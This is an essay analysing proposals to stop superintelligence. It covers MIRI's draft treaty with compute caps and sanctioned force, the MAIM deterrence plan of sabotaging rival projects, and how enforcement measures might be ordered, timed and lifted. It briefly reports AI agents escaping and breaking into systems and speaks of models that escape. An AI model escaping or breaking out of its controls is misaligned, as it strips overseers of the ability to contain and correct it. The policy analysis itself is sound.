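In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Members would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and inspectors would check how the owners used them. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

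The strongest response is triggered by credible evidence that a state, signatory or not, is building superintelligence or is about to try. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed or would take too long, a member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by force. Other members would commit not to treat a limited operation of this kind as an act of aggression.

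Under this design, no veto can block a member's response, as one could under Resolution 2118. But each member judges the evidence for itself, and could be as wrong as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons. The operations limit is precise, and inspectors could verify it. The ban on research is much vaguer, since a paper on making training more efficient might bring superintelligence closer or only save electricity. The promise not to retaliate would be weakest when members most needed it, because a nuclear power whose data centre had just exploded would have to accept the attacker's word that the operation was limited.

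The institute's researchers present force as a last resort and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their best argument for allowing force in the agreement is that states afraid of extinction might use it anyway, and that agreeing on the conditions for force and the steps to take before it would make a mistake less likely. This is persuasive if the members are already inside a working inspection system, but much less so for a country that never signed, since under the UN Charter other states can't give themselves the right to attack it.

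In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a response that requires no agreement between states. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival a decisive advantage, and they want governments to turn this expectation into a stable deterrent. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any rival can respond alone, starting with spying and covert tampering with training runs and escalating, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

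Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence plan proposed by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, needs no vote and leaves little room for free riding, because a frightened rival has reason enough to act alone. Its weaknesses lie in deciding when to respond. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that such deterrence needs red lines that both sides understand, can observe, and have set early enough to leave time for a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that do AI research on their own and so improve very quickly. With AI already writing most of Anthropic's code, developers seem to be approaching that point gradually, so a rival has no obvious day on which to object, the same problem Russia had with weapons deliveries to Ukraine.

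Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller were among those who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes after it, whereas a saboteur would have to strike before any harm had been done. The saboteur also couldn't be sure of having found every copy of the model or every data centre, and the victim might then retaliate against targets other than computers.

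A state that weighs the harm of a rival's superintelligence against the harm of needless sabotage may act on little evidence, which risks escalation. If a government thinks the superintelligence would do it 99 times as much harm as a needless act of sabotage, it should act once it is more than 1 percent sure that the rival is about to succeed. Governments that acted at that level of confidence would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and their rivals would have good reason to apply the same rule to them. A government that feared the resulting war as much as the superintelligence would wait until it was more than 50 percent sure, which might be too late.

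Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that fully automated AI research is the activity most worth forbidding, and that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp line or perfect intelligence. Even a modest chance of losing a data centre worth billions may make a developer hold back. They also think the scheme gives rivals a reason to talk about thresholds and inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already recommended that governments explain their ladder of escalation to one another and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

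These replies have some force, since a vague threat can delay a target, as Russia's warnings did. But the scheme works best after the rivals have agreed on what counts as a dangerous project and how to inspect one, and by then they would have much of a treaty. Until then, a government whose training run failed would struggle to tell whether a rival had sabotaged it or its own engineers had made a mistake.

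### What responders could settle beforehand

Whether an AI agreement sets a ban or a ceiling, its members could settle four things before they know who will be accused: the order of the measures, the deadline for deciding, what happens if they can't decide, and how the measures end.

Members should start with measures they would be willing to impose on a friend. An outside audit, closer monitoring and a halt to further scaling of the system impose little burden, are easy to reverse and can be justified on fairly weak evidence. Restrictions on chips and trade would come later, and only if the developer or its government refused to cooperate. Under a ban, members could rank offences by whether the forbidden act was an accident promptly reported, a concealed accident or a deliberate policy. Under a ceiling, they could rank offences by the size of the excess, though an estimate uncertain by a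 factor of ten can't support many separate levels of response.

A deadline keeps a request for more evidence from becoming a refusal to act. Suppose the technical body has two weeks after a complaint to report, and the members have another two weeks to vote. If the accused blocks access, the body still reports on time with the evidence it has and records the obstruction, which counts as a separate breach. If the red line is a ceiling, the body publishes one figure, calculated by the method agreed in advance. Thirty days was a tolerable wait for sanctions on Iran, but OpenAI's agents went from escape to break-in in only a few days, so a system that is still running may need to be halted temporarily within hours. Members could accept that more readily if the halt lapsed after the first two weeks unless the technical body supported it.

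The default rule determines who benefits from a deadlock. If the first measure takes effect unless two-thirds of the members vote to stop it, a divided group still responds. The deficit votes showed that barring only the accused from voting on its own case isn't enough. Members with a similar case pending should stand aside too. If the only members with advanced laboratories are the United States and China, these exclusions may leave the decision to states that neither would accept as judges. The two might instead agree to automatic audits and leave anything harsher to a vote. Even that small response would be more than either has promised so far.

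A default also makes false or spiteful complaints more damaging. The Iran deal let one participant start the process alone. An AI agreement could require two participants, or a finding by the technical body. This would be particularly useful with a ceiling, because a single pessimistic assessor can push an average over it. The EU's experience in 2016 suggests that whoever files the complaint will come under pressure not to. A technical body required to file whenever its own test or estimate exceeds the limit would at least be unable to bargain over whether to file.

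Members still have to carry out the measures at home, ideally under laws they passed in advance. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, an American law already required sanctions, and President Bill Clinton imposed them within two days. Pakistan knew it would face the same sanctions but still tested later that month. By July Congress had exempted the credits that helped American farmers sell wheat to Pakistan, and in October it let the president waive most of the rest. The law produced a fast response but couldn't keep the sanctions in place once they began costing American voters money. Members could prepare for such losses by agreeing to share them, for instance by compensating a chip maker that loses its largest customer.

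Some of the response could be built into the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, describes how chips might enforce limits on their own use. If a chip needed a new licence every few months, the response to a violation would be not to renew it, so the violator would be penalised even if nobody acted. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a compliant country's chips, and chips already in use would be unaffected.

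The process for lifting penalties deserves as much care as the process for imposing them. The reversed veto had made the old UN sanctions on Iran easy to restore, but once they returned, Iran could get them lifted only through a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran therefore had little reason to expect that cooperation would be rewarded. An AI agreement could end each measure when inspectors certify that the violator has taken specified steps, unless the members vote to extend the measure.

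For a ban on an act, those steps might be closing the route by which a model escaped and accounting for every copy. Returning to compliance with a ban on a capability is harder, because a developer that deletes a forbidden model can't easily prove that it kept no copy, and inspectors might have to settle for sealed chips and continued monitoring. With a ceiling, the developer could add safeguards and ask for a new estimate. If the measures were imposed and lifted whenever the estimate crossed 1 in 10,000, a small revision could restart the dispute, so members might lift them only once it fell below, say, 1 in 20,000. The assessors would also have to tell the developer in advance which safeguards would bring their estimate down that far. If they can't, the developer has no way to get the measures lifted and may decide it has nothing to gain by stopping.
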